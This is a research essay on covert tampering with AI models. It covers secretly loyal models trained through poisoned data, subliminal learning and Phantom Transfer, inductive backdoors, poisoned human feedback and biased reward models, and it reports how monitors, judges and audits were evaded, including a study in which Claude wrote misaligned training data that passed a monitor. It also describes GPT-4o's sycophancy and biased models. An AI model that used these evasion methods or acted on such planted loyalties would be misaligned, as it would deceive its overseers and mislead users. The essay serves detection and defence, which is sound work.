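### Looking for the poison in the data

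Few reviewers would approve a training set in which most conversations encourage political violence. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on positive examples diluted with ordinary WildChat conversations. They kept the poison at roughly 48,000 example readings, counting repeats, and increased the clean data until the most diluted mixture totalled about 1.5 million readings.

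Dilution had little effect on the loyalty, but it made the poisoned data harder for a monitor to pick out. The monitor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning).

| Share of poisoned data | Activation rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
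| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

None of the three models ever favoured other politicians. The static techniques did even worse than before, with a detection rate of at most 3.3% at level 4.

The counts in the last two columns are tiny, so the percentages they give (71%, 60% and 33%) are very rough, but they are still encouraging for a developer. A sample of 100 from the most diluted mixture should contain about three poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave one of them its top rating. The other two top-rated conversations were sexually explicit or otherwise lurid chats from WildChat. If a third of top-rated conversations are poisoned, a person who reads ten of them has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one poisoned conversation. One is enough to show a problem, because a clean training set for an assistant should contain no practical advice on political violence.

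Rarer poison would be harder to find. If it made up 0.01% of the data and the monitor performed as it did here, giving its top rating to a third of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the clean ones, only about one top-rated conversation in 600 would be poisoned. The monitor also had an easy target. Conversations that trained a model to be loyal to Halden, the maker of water meters, would be harder to spot, because an assistant recommending Halden's meters would look ordinary. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can craft data to evade monitoring altogether.

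### The cost of searching

An auditor without the training data could test possible loyalties one at a time. For each candidate principal and each candidate condition, the auditor would run several audits and check whether the model behaves differently from the controls. The number of audits is the product of the three quantities. With 100 possible principals, 50 conditions and 20 runs of each combination, it is

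100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 audits.

Also running them all on the original model would double the number of runs. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a moderately long list, and recommend starting with the most likely principals and merging similar conditions.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more optimistic, on the grounds that the list of plausible principals is short and their models would have to misbehave in fairly predictable ways. The example above shrinks to 25,000 audits with the paper's 25 high-priority principals, but grows to two million with 2,000 principals, the upper end of its longer list.

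Listing the conditions to test may be harder than paying for the audits. At an assumed price of one dollar each, 100,000 audits would cost less than many companies spend on a single engineer. People can name the world's leaders and the heads of AI companies, but nobody has a comparable list of situations in which a model might do one of them a favour. If the right condition isn't among the 50, all the audits will miss it, and the results at level 4 suggest that having the right principal does not make up for this.

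A large search also produces false alarms. Suppose a model that hasn't been tampered with gives a loyal-looking answer in 20% of runs, well below the rate Petri found for the smallest untrained Qwen. The chance of ten or more such answers in 20 runs is about 0.26%, so a search of 5,000 combinations would produce about 13 false alarms. The auditor would have to run each of these again, with controls.

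### White-box attempts

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and encouraged others to examine their models' internals. Some groups have since tried white-box methods on similar models. The hackathon helped, since Lamerton supplied test models for it without revealing whom, if anyone, they were trained to favour. The page for one of them, *sl-organism-c-7b*, says only that finding this out is the exercise.

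*LoyalLens*, a detection tool with its own small models, trained a loyal model and a control on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A linear probe, the kind of detector that caught sleeper agents, then told the two models apart perfectly from their internal activity (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that had nothing to do with the principal. Since the training data differed only in the loyal answers, the difference in activity must come from those.

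An auditor could not simply use this probe on a suspicious model, though. The *LoyalLens* probe was trained using the loyal model and its near-identical twin, and a probe trained for one principal did not work for another. An auditor who doesn't know the principal would have neither the examples nor the twin. The probe's perfect score, which the tool's documentation contrasts with the 0% that black-box audits achieved, was for telling two known models apart, a much easier task than finding an unknown loyalty in one.

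The same project tried to measure whether its models pursued the principal's interests as a goal. It modelled each decision's tilt towards the principal as a constant plus an amount that grows with how much the principal has at stake. The models favoured the principal, but not noticeably more when the stakes were higher. This is closer to a fixed bias than a goal, and such test models are still far from an assistant that works out for itself how to serve someone.

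Another hackathon entry, *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, consists of ten small Qwen models, each with a control, for testing whether probes carry over from one principal to another. The principals include states, companies and an AI executive. Black-box methods did much better on these than on the models trained to favour the politician, with top detection rates between 20% and 80%, though apparently from very few trials. Questioning can therefore expose some narrow loyalties, but its success depends heavily on how the model was trained.

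A method that doesn't require a guess about the principal may be more useful to a real auditor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. If this worked on the models trained to favour the politician, an auditor with a copy of the original Qwen might get them to write about A.

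There are reasons not to expect too much from it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily researchers can read a hidden behaviour depends heavily on how it was trained in. Fine-tuning a finished model, as Lamerton and Roger did, often leaves clearer traces than mixing the behaviour into more realistic training. Results on models with hidden goals are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for sabotage and deception, cites one study in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal, and another in which white-box methods gave an AI auditor no advantage.

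### What limits the experiment

All the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest came from a family that was already old when the paper appeared, so the paper's results may not carry over to the models companies now deploy. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that deliberately flawed models can also have unrelated damage, although the low KL divergence makes this less of a worry here.

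The loyalty also did not carry over reliably to Petri's audits, which is a more serious limit. It did generalise to some extent, since the 70% activation rate came from conversations written by Grok 4 with user traits, writing styles and patterns of escalation that were absent from the training data. But when Petri improvised the conversations, the three main models acted on the loyalty in at most half of the audits, even though Petri was given full details of the principal and the condition. The diluted models did so in 3 of 60. Petri therefore detected so little partly because the models often did not act on the loyalty during its audits. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more dependable. This would make it more dangerous, but might also make it easier to detect.

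They did not test whether the loyalty survives later training. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* trained the smallest model further and found the loyalty about as hard to detect as before, but that training was designed to preserve it. Ordinary safety training might not remove the loyalty, just as it did not remove the sleeper agents' backdoors. But safety training often includes requests for help with violence, and it might remove the loyalty if some of those requests come from users who support A.

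## Value shifts carried by innocent-looking data

Most of the conversations that taught a model to favour politician A encouraged political violence, so a reviewer who read a few would have objected. Other training data can change a model's preferences without containing anything objectionable. The usual result is a diffuse value shift, which has no trigger and slightly affects answers on many topics.

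### Owls and number lists

In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's preference from data that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following year. They were studying distillation, a common way of building models in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reuses their code and sets out the steps:

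1. The researchers give a model a system prompt telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that refers to owls, openly or subtly.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists.

A control student trains the same way on lists from a copy of the model without the owl prompt. When the researchers then ask about favourite animals, the teacher's student favours owls, although it has trained only on numbers.

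The size of the effect varies a great deal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 animals. In the Qwen model they used, a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not pass to the student, and a liking for peacocks passed only when the student went through the data ten times instead of twice. More serious traits can pass too. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) reports a transfer rate of about 30% for malicious responses. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack when working as an agent transferred, but also that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. According to research cited in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the trait can disappear if the student is tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

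### Why numbers can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering, the technique of adding a pattern of numbers (a vector) to a model's internal activity. They measured how the owl prompt, or one like it, changes the teacher's activity, and how training changes the student's:

*v*(teacher) = average of [*h*(original model, trait prompt) − *h*(original model, neutral prompt)]

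*v*(student) = average of [*h*(student, neutral prompt) − *h*(original model, neutral prompt)]

Here *h* is the model's internal activity, and the average runs over many requests for number lists. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine rose steadily as the student trained, but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

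The vectors also caused the preference. When the researchers removed *v*(teacher) from the teacher's activity while it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost no preference for the animal. Undoing the change along *v*(student) in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

On this account, the teacher is roughly the original model plus one vector. The vector represents a trait, such as a fondness for cats, but adding it also slightly alters many unrelated choices, including which number comes next in a list. Training on each list therefore moves the student slightly along the same vector. These small shifts add up because they are consistent, so the student acquires the fondness for cats along with the number habits.

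This only works if both models started from the same weights. A model that started from different weights represents cats differently, so its vector for cats changes its choice of numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues tested vectors from the model OLMo on number lists written by Qwen, the vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the lists.

Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. People often fine-tune open models this way because it takes fewer computing resources. The finding is weaker evidence about models whose developers retrain every weight.

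The need for a shared base model also limits who could use the effect. An outsider would need a copy of the model the victim will train, which is easy to get for an open model but not for a leading closed one. Insiders and the developer have such copies. The developer could also pass on a trait by accident if it trained one model on text from another with the same base.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) avoided the shared-model condition. The teacher answered everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, instead of continuing number lists. The researchers instructed it in the system prompt to feel warmly about one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They also asked for short answers and discarded any that hinted at the target, so the result looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be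 brief.

The experiment used two teacher models, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, and four student models. After training, each student answered 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...", completed with a category such as religion. The preference passed from teacher to student in nearly all combinations, including from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target.

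The team then tried to clean the data before training. One filter used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge, and the team told it the attack's method and target and which model had written the answers. Another defence had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's answers. For comparison, the third column shows the effect of removing a random tenth of the data.

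| Target | Poisoned answers the judge flagged | Named as favourite: random tenth removed | Named as favourite: after the judge | Named as favourite: after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. But the judge missed at least 94% of the poisoned answers for every target. The answers it caught had some link to the target, such as a British turn of phrase.

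Filters that looked for unusual word counts flagged at most 5.4% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as in clean data. Four statistical methods that look for odd clusters among the examples also failed. The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisoned answers for the same four targets, data no defender would have. Filtering with this classifier stopped the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

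The judge's failure is less surprising because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard any answer in which it detected warmth towards the target. The later test therefore included only answers that the model had already passed. A more capable judge might find more. The researchers saw nothing wrong in the answers, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

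The paper describes the effect of rewriting as marginal, which seems too harsh. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting cut the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24% and the preferences for Catholicism and Stalin by more than half, but the preference for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A developer could not rely on rewriting, though in these two models it usually weakened the preference more than the judge did.

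Phantom Transfer also has a weakness that the 250-document backdoor of Souly and colleagues lacked. Its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Slipping a few hundred documents into an enormous training set would presumably achieve nothing. A supplier who writes a whole fine-tuning dataset, or an employee who chooses the model that writes it, would have a much better chance of success.

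An attacker also can't predict the result well. When the team poisoned models in favour of 30 public figures, the strength of the shift varied widely between figures, although larger models shifted towards more of them. After training on the same Reagan dataset, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, while Gemma 4 named him only 6% of the time. The order was reversed for Catholicism, which Qwen named 12% of the time and Gemma 38%.

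### When the models need not match

Steering vectors don't seem to explain Phantom Transfer. When Draganov and colleagues steered the teacher instead of prompting it, the preference transferred only weakly, even though the steered answers praised the target openly. They suggest that models learn many of the same associations from ordinary text, so any of them would associate certain slight habits of wording and framing with Britain or Catholicism. The effect was stronger when the original question left the teacher more freedom in how to answer, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

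A second exception involves preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that someone can give a model a hidden trait just by choosing which pairs to keep from an ordinary collection. That person doesn't have to write any pairs, so every pair a reviewer reads is genuine. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested the method on the model that had guided the selection and on four unrelated ones, and confirmed that the trait passes between different models.

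The shared-model condition therefore still seems to hold for number lists, which have few associations that all models learn, but not for ordinary prose. It also held when Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, passed a preference to a student model through a judging model's scores. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

### Harmless facts that add up

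The attacks in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Jan Betley and colleagues, December 2025) rely on what a model already knows. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on biographical facts about Hitler, each innocuous by itself, led it to take on his persona. The shared-model condition doesn't apply here, because the examples are facts that any model might know rather than traces of one teacher's internal activity.

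The paper also introduced inductive backdoors, for which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data. Suppose, to take an invented example, that someone trains a model to answer questions dated 1955, 1965 and 1985 in the manner of Britain's prime minister at the time. The model might then answer a question dated 1995 in the manner of John Major, although the examples mention neither him nor that year, because it has learned the rule and can apply it using its general knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne cite this work as a sign that new methods of poisoning will keep appearing.

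Even when the trigger isn't in the data, a filter may still recognise the pattern. Draganov and colleagues tried their defences on two of Betley's datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A judge told about the attack removed every poisoned example from both. Counting words worked perfectly on the Hitler dataset but caught nothing in the other. These attacks are therefore easier to filter out than Phantom Transfer if the defender knows the rule, but a real defender usually wouldn't.

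Betley had earlier led the study of insecure code that first described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this effect, and reproduces it in models with as few as 500 million parameters.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is more predictable than it looks. They compared how the original model represents the training data with how it represents each test question. The closer the two were, the more malicious the answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A developer who had the data could use this to decide which questions to test first. But Li and colleagues found no single direction of "misalignment"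 in the internal activity that carried over from one misaligned model to another, so a detector built from one model might miss misalignment in another.

### Data that passed a safety screen

AI companies screen training data for worrying content before they use it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a stress test of this defence, which *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes as deliberately one-sided. The researchers had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small research model misaligned without triggering a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded.

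An outsider would not normally have a company's monitor to practise on, but an insider might. The resulting models were small, Anthropic never deployed them, and the monitor is one of several defences the company uses. The team also suggests using the examples to test and improve future monitors. Still, the result makes a clean screening report less reassuring, because the data came from a model that the company could have used for ordinary research the same day.

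These shifts are hard to detect partly because screening usually judges each example separately. Clarke and colleagues found that their poisoned number lists became effective only when mixed with clean ones, and concluded that judging examples separately can underestimate what a dataset will teach. In Phantom Transfer, a single answer may contain too little of the signal for any reader to detect. With an inductive backdoor, a reader has to put several examples together to see the rule.

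Some newer methods therefore examine the data's overall effect on a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for a prompt that would give a model the same habits as training on the suspicious data. If the search produces something like "you love owls", the defender has learned the trait without having to guess it. The method recovered hidden traits from the selected preference pairs, including with models unrelated to the one that guided the selection. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, which requires the original model but not the training data.

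Preventing the shift is harder if the defender doesn't know which trait to prevent. Liu and colleagues limited how far a student could drift towards a known trait during training, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* points out that most existing preventive methods also require the defender to know the trait. A developer could guard against malice or favouritism towards itself in this way, but probably wouldn't think to guard against a preference for one maker of water meters.

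### Is a political slant easy to find?

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because it will show up if evaluators repeatedly ask a model about sensitive topics. They think these evaluations mainly lack staff and money.

Experiments support this. Draganov and colleagues asked their models simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had a second model judge whether anything seemed off. It flagged the models with the plain Reagan preference in every test. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used system prompts to make a model believe in a conspiracy theory and let that belief influence its answers without mentioning it. General political questions, none of them about the theory, reliably revealed the difference.

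These successes have limits. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* also flagged a clean model as suspicious in 30% of tests. Questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger, and Petri, the automated auditing agent, barely distinguished any of the poisoned models from the clean one. In *Don't Change My View*, the steering came from a prompt, so the same model without the prompt was available for comparison. An auditor examining a finished commercial model may have no clean version to compare it with.

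Ordinary models also have leanings. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, who co-supervised the work by Clarke and colleagues, describes a test in which people asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This leaning may have arisen by accident, as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions apparently did, but an auditor looking for a secret loyalty to Anthropic could take it as evidence of one. The auditor would also struggle to tell a planted shift of the same size from such leanings without knowing how the model behaved before.

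### Measuring DeepSeek

The US government has measured political slant in models that people use. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

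The rates behind this ratio were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. At the 5% rate, someone who asked ten of these questions in English would have about a 60% chance of seeing no such answer. Banerjee and Aarne argue that repeated questioning can find a slant like this. However, distinguishing 5% from 3% would take many questions.

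Detecting the slant also requires testing in the right language. CAISI later applied an expanded version of the test to Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the slant. The language of the prompt in effect acts as a very common trigger, whether or not anyone intended it to.

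None of these figures is evidence of covert tampering. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that governments which control their country's media already influence language models through the training data. In an audit across countries, they found that models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They acknowledge that this comparison is only a correlation, and it is one of six studies in the paper. But their findings mean that a model trained on a lot of Chinese text could lean towards the Chinese government without anyone at the company arranging it.

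Some of the slant is probably deliberate, but that doesn't make it covert. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* connects it with the party's policy of guiding public opinion, which is official and has a published name. Users in Europe may well not know about the policy, so the slant can mislead them much as a secret one would.

### The dispute over neutrality

CAISI avoided part of the argument about neutrality by counting misleading claims instead of scoring opinions. Someone still had to list the narratives and decide which were misleading, and a Chinese agency would presumably have written a different list. The evaluation tested for one government's narratives and was released with a statement by the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates".

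Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government require ideological neutrality in the models it buys, but they admit that assessing neutrality involves subjective judgement and easily becomes political. They call the prospect of uncontroversial government assessments "fraught". People who disagree about politics also disagree about what counts as a balanced answer, so a developer has no agreed target to train towards.

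To detect tampering, comparing a model with its earlier versions may be more useful than measuring how far it is from neutral. If a town hall's assistant becomes more favourable to private water companies from one version to the next, an auditor can establish this without deciding how favourable it ought to be. The auditor can then ask the developer to explain the change. The comparison requires old versions and a fixed set of questions, and it won't reveal a slant that was present in the first version.

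### How long a shift lasts

Evidence is mixed on whether a value shift survives further training. In one set of experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But the Swedish agency consistently found in its tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant.

The difference may arise because a small fine-tuning set can undo the effect of another, whereas a slant from pretraining may rest on millions of documents. Banerjee and Aarne note that such a bias is hard to trace to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and hard to remove without making the model less capable. Later training with human feedback can suppress the obvious signs while subtler ones remain. It is not known which pattern a preference planted by Phantom Transfer would follow through months of further training at a company.

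Subliminal learning could also pass a shift to the next model, because companies use existing models to write training data for new ones. *Beyond Owls* raises the possibility that complex kinds of misalignment could spread through such data. If the new model starts from the same base weights, even number lists or code might be enough to pass on the shift. If the company pretrains it from scratch, Phantom Transfer suggests that ordinary prose could still pass on a preference, though probably only if the altered model wrote a large share of the data.

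Filtering the text for signs of the preference would not reliably prevent this. Records of which model wrote each training example would help more, but only after someone had discovered the tampering by other means. The developer could then find everything the altered model contributed, remove it and train again.

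## Tampered reward models and graders

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the answers a model writes, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. If a tampered grader scored some kinds slightly too high, the finished model would have a preference that its developer did not choose. Reviewers might catch poisoned training text by checking the data, but here they could read every prompt and answer in the training run and find nothing false or harmful.

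### From scores to habits

When developers train a model on a grader's scores, they commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model trained on the scores alone can end up repeating a narrow range of text that the grader happens to like. The penalty is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, multiplied by a number, β, that the developer chooses. Training then aims for the highest value of

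average reward − β × KL divergence

At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this total. Every answer must therefore offer the same gain from a little extra probability. For an answer with reward *r*, that gain is *r* − β × [ln(*P*(trained) / *P*(start)) + 1]. Setting it to the same constant for all answers and solving gives

*P*(trained) = *P*(start) × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

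where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) contains a full proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The formula is much older than language models, though. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

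Suppose ten firms, including Halden, submit equally good bids for a town's water meters, and an honestly trained assistant recommends each firm 10% of the time. The odds that it recommends Halden are 1 to 9. Adding a hidden bonus of β to the score of every answer that recommends Halden multiplies those odds by exp(1), or about 2.72. They become 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%. A bonus of 3β multiplies the original odds by about 20 and raises the probability to about 69%. The honest part of the score is the same with or without the bonus, so it doesn't affect this calculation.

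| Hidden bonus | Odds multiplied by | An answer given 10% of the time becomes | An answer given 0.1% of the time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| β/2 | 1.65 | 15% | 0.16% |
| β | 2.72 | 23% | 0.27% |
| 3β | 20.1 | 69% | 2.0% |
| 5β | 148 | 94% | 13% |

The smaller bonuses would be hard for a customer to notice. With a bonus of β, a town that ran 20 such tenders would see Halden recommended four or five times instead of twice, but an honest assistant would also recommend it four or more times by chance in about 13% of such sets of 20 tenders.

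A grader is much better at strengthening an existing tendency than at creating a new one, as the last column of the table suggests. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two would take a bonus of nearly 14β, and an answer that the model never writes during training never gets a score. A culprit could therefore easily use a grader to make the model favour one of ten plausible suppliers, but would struggle to train it to carry out an elaborate scheme on Halden's behalf without first using some other method to make the model attempt it occasionally.

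The same bonus also has more effect when β is small. A bonus of 0.1 points raises Halden from 10% to 23% if β is 0.1 points, but to 94% if β is 0.02 points. The formula describes real training less reliably at such low values. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that with a small β, training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers instead of reaching the ideal distribution. A small hidden bonus might then determine which answers those are.

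### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This was an accident, judging by OpenAI's account, but it is still the best-documented case of a change in reward signals reaching a very large number of users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

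The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish the size or weight of any signal, so outsiders can't calculate how much each contributed.

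The formula shows how such a combination can go wrong even when no grader is faulty. In an invented example, the starting model gives an answer that flatters the user 10% of the time, and the main grader marks that answer down by 2β. Training reduces its probability to about 1.5%. The developer then halves the main grader's weight, which cuts the penalty to β, and adds user ratings that favour the flattering answer by 2β. The net effect is a bonus of β, which raises the probability to 23%. Someone could cause this deliberately by changing two weights in a configuration file, and a colleague who inspected either grader would find it working as designed.

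Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

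The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up would be expected to do well on a test that counts them. An evaluation that shares a grader's bias can't reveal it, whether the bias is accidental or planted.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday these had exposed the problem. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The sycophantic model was in use for four or five days.

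*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought that including any thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Lowe also believed the April update was the first to use such a reward. This is a little unclear, because OpenAI's first statement describes user ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while its second calls the signal an addition.

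The episode shows that a change in the reward signals can pass a large company's full review and alter the behaviour of its main product, but not that someone who made such a change deliberately could keep it hidden. The sycophancy appeared in many kinds of conversation and was strong enough for ordinary users to recognise. A bias towards one supplier of water meters would affect few conversations, and no user would see enough of them to notice a pattern. OpenAI's staff also knew which signals they had changed and had good reason to look for the cause, whereas an insider who had hidden a reward bonus would try to steer them away from it.

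OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The second promise matters more for detecting tampering, because an attacker can choose a bias that no metric covers, and a tester's vague sense that something is wrong may then be the only warning.

### Poisoned human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied how a dishonest annotator could deliberately corrupt a reward signal. The annotator would write harmful requests, add a secret trigger word to each, and mark the more harmful of two answers as better. If the attack works, anyone who later adds the word to a request gets an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

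Rando and Tramèr simulated this with Anthropic's public set of human judgements and Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of judgements corrupted | Correct without the trigger | Correct with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
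| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Corrupting 0.5% of the judgements (212 conversations) was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary examples didn't fall even when 10% of the judgements were corrupted, so a developer who tested it on clean data would not have noticed the tampering.

Passing the backdoor on to the chat model was much harder. The attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the judgements, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. At 4%, the reward model was badly corrupted, but the chat model trained on its scores still refused. Corrupting 3% was enough if the developer trained on the prompts twice or if the attacker corrupted only conversations about a single topic, such as murder.

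The formula suggests that the gap exists partly because the attacker can influence the score of a harmful answer but can't make the model write one, and a model that has already learned to refuse rarely writes one. Rando and Tramèr offer another explanation, that this kind of training has to tolerate many wrong labels anyway because honest annotators often disagree.

When the attack worked, the trigger made the model give harmful answers even on topics that the attacker's poisoned examples didn't cover. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not have this effect. Screening the data for harmful content wouldn't have helped detect the attack, because safety training data is supposed to contain harmful requests.

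An attacker would need to control about one annotator in twenty if all annotators did the same amount of work, and the experiment assumed that nobody checked the labels. Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical, and the essay *Secretly Loyal AIs* also calls it improbable that anyone would subvert human feedback. Both judgements are about annotators. An employee who controls the reward model doesn't need any annotators, because that person can train it on different data or replace it, and can also choose the prompts used to train the chat model.

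The study is three years old and used small models, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems. Rando and Tramèr also warned in it that checking feedback might become even harder if developers automatically used ratings from millions of untrusted users. About a year and a half later, OpenAI traced part of its sycophancy problem to a reward based on such ratings.

### AI judges and biased reward models

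AI models that follow a written rubric now do much of the scoring that annotators once did. Changing the rubric takes about as much skill as changing Grok's system prompt did, but the edit has no visible effect until a model is trained on the resulting scores. By then the effect is in that model's weights, and restoring the old rubric doesn't remove it.

The edit needn't mention Halden. A line that rewards "suppliers with a long record of public contracts" might favour the firm just as well if its rivals were young companies, and its author could defend it in a meeting. A colleague would have to know the water meter market to object.

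Tampering with the judging model itself doesn't leave even this trace. Kim and Choi found that a judge can pass a preference to a student model through its scores alone, but only when both were built on the same model. A company that uses one of its own models to judge the next version may well meet that condition. An outsider who offers a free reward model for download usually wouldn't, but could train it to score certain answers higher, which doesn't require shared weights.

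A downloaded reward model is likely to have strange preferences even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases in a reward model and repeatedly refine its guesses. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with made-up content.

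The search could help an auditor with access to a suspect grader, because the auditor doesn't have to guess the bias in advance. But a planted preference for Halden might appear in the same list as accidental oddities such as extra spaces, with nothing to mark it as deliberate. The search might also miss a preference that depends on a trigger, since the proposed examples would have to include the trigger.

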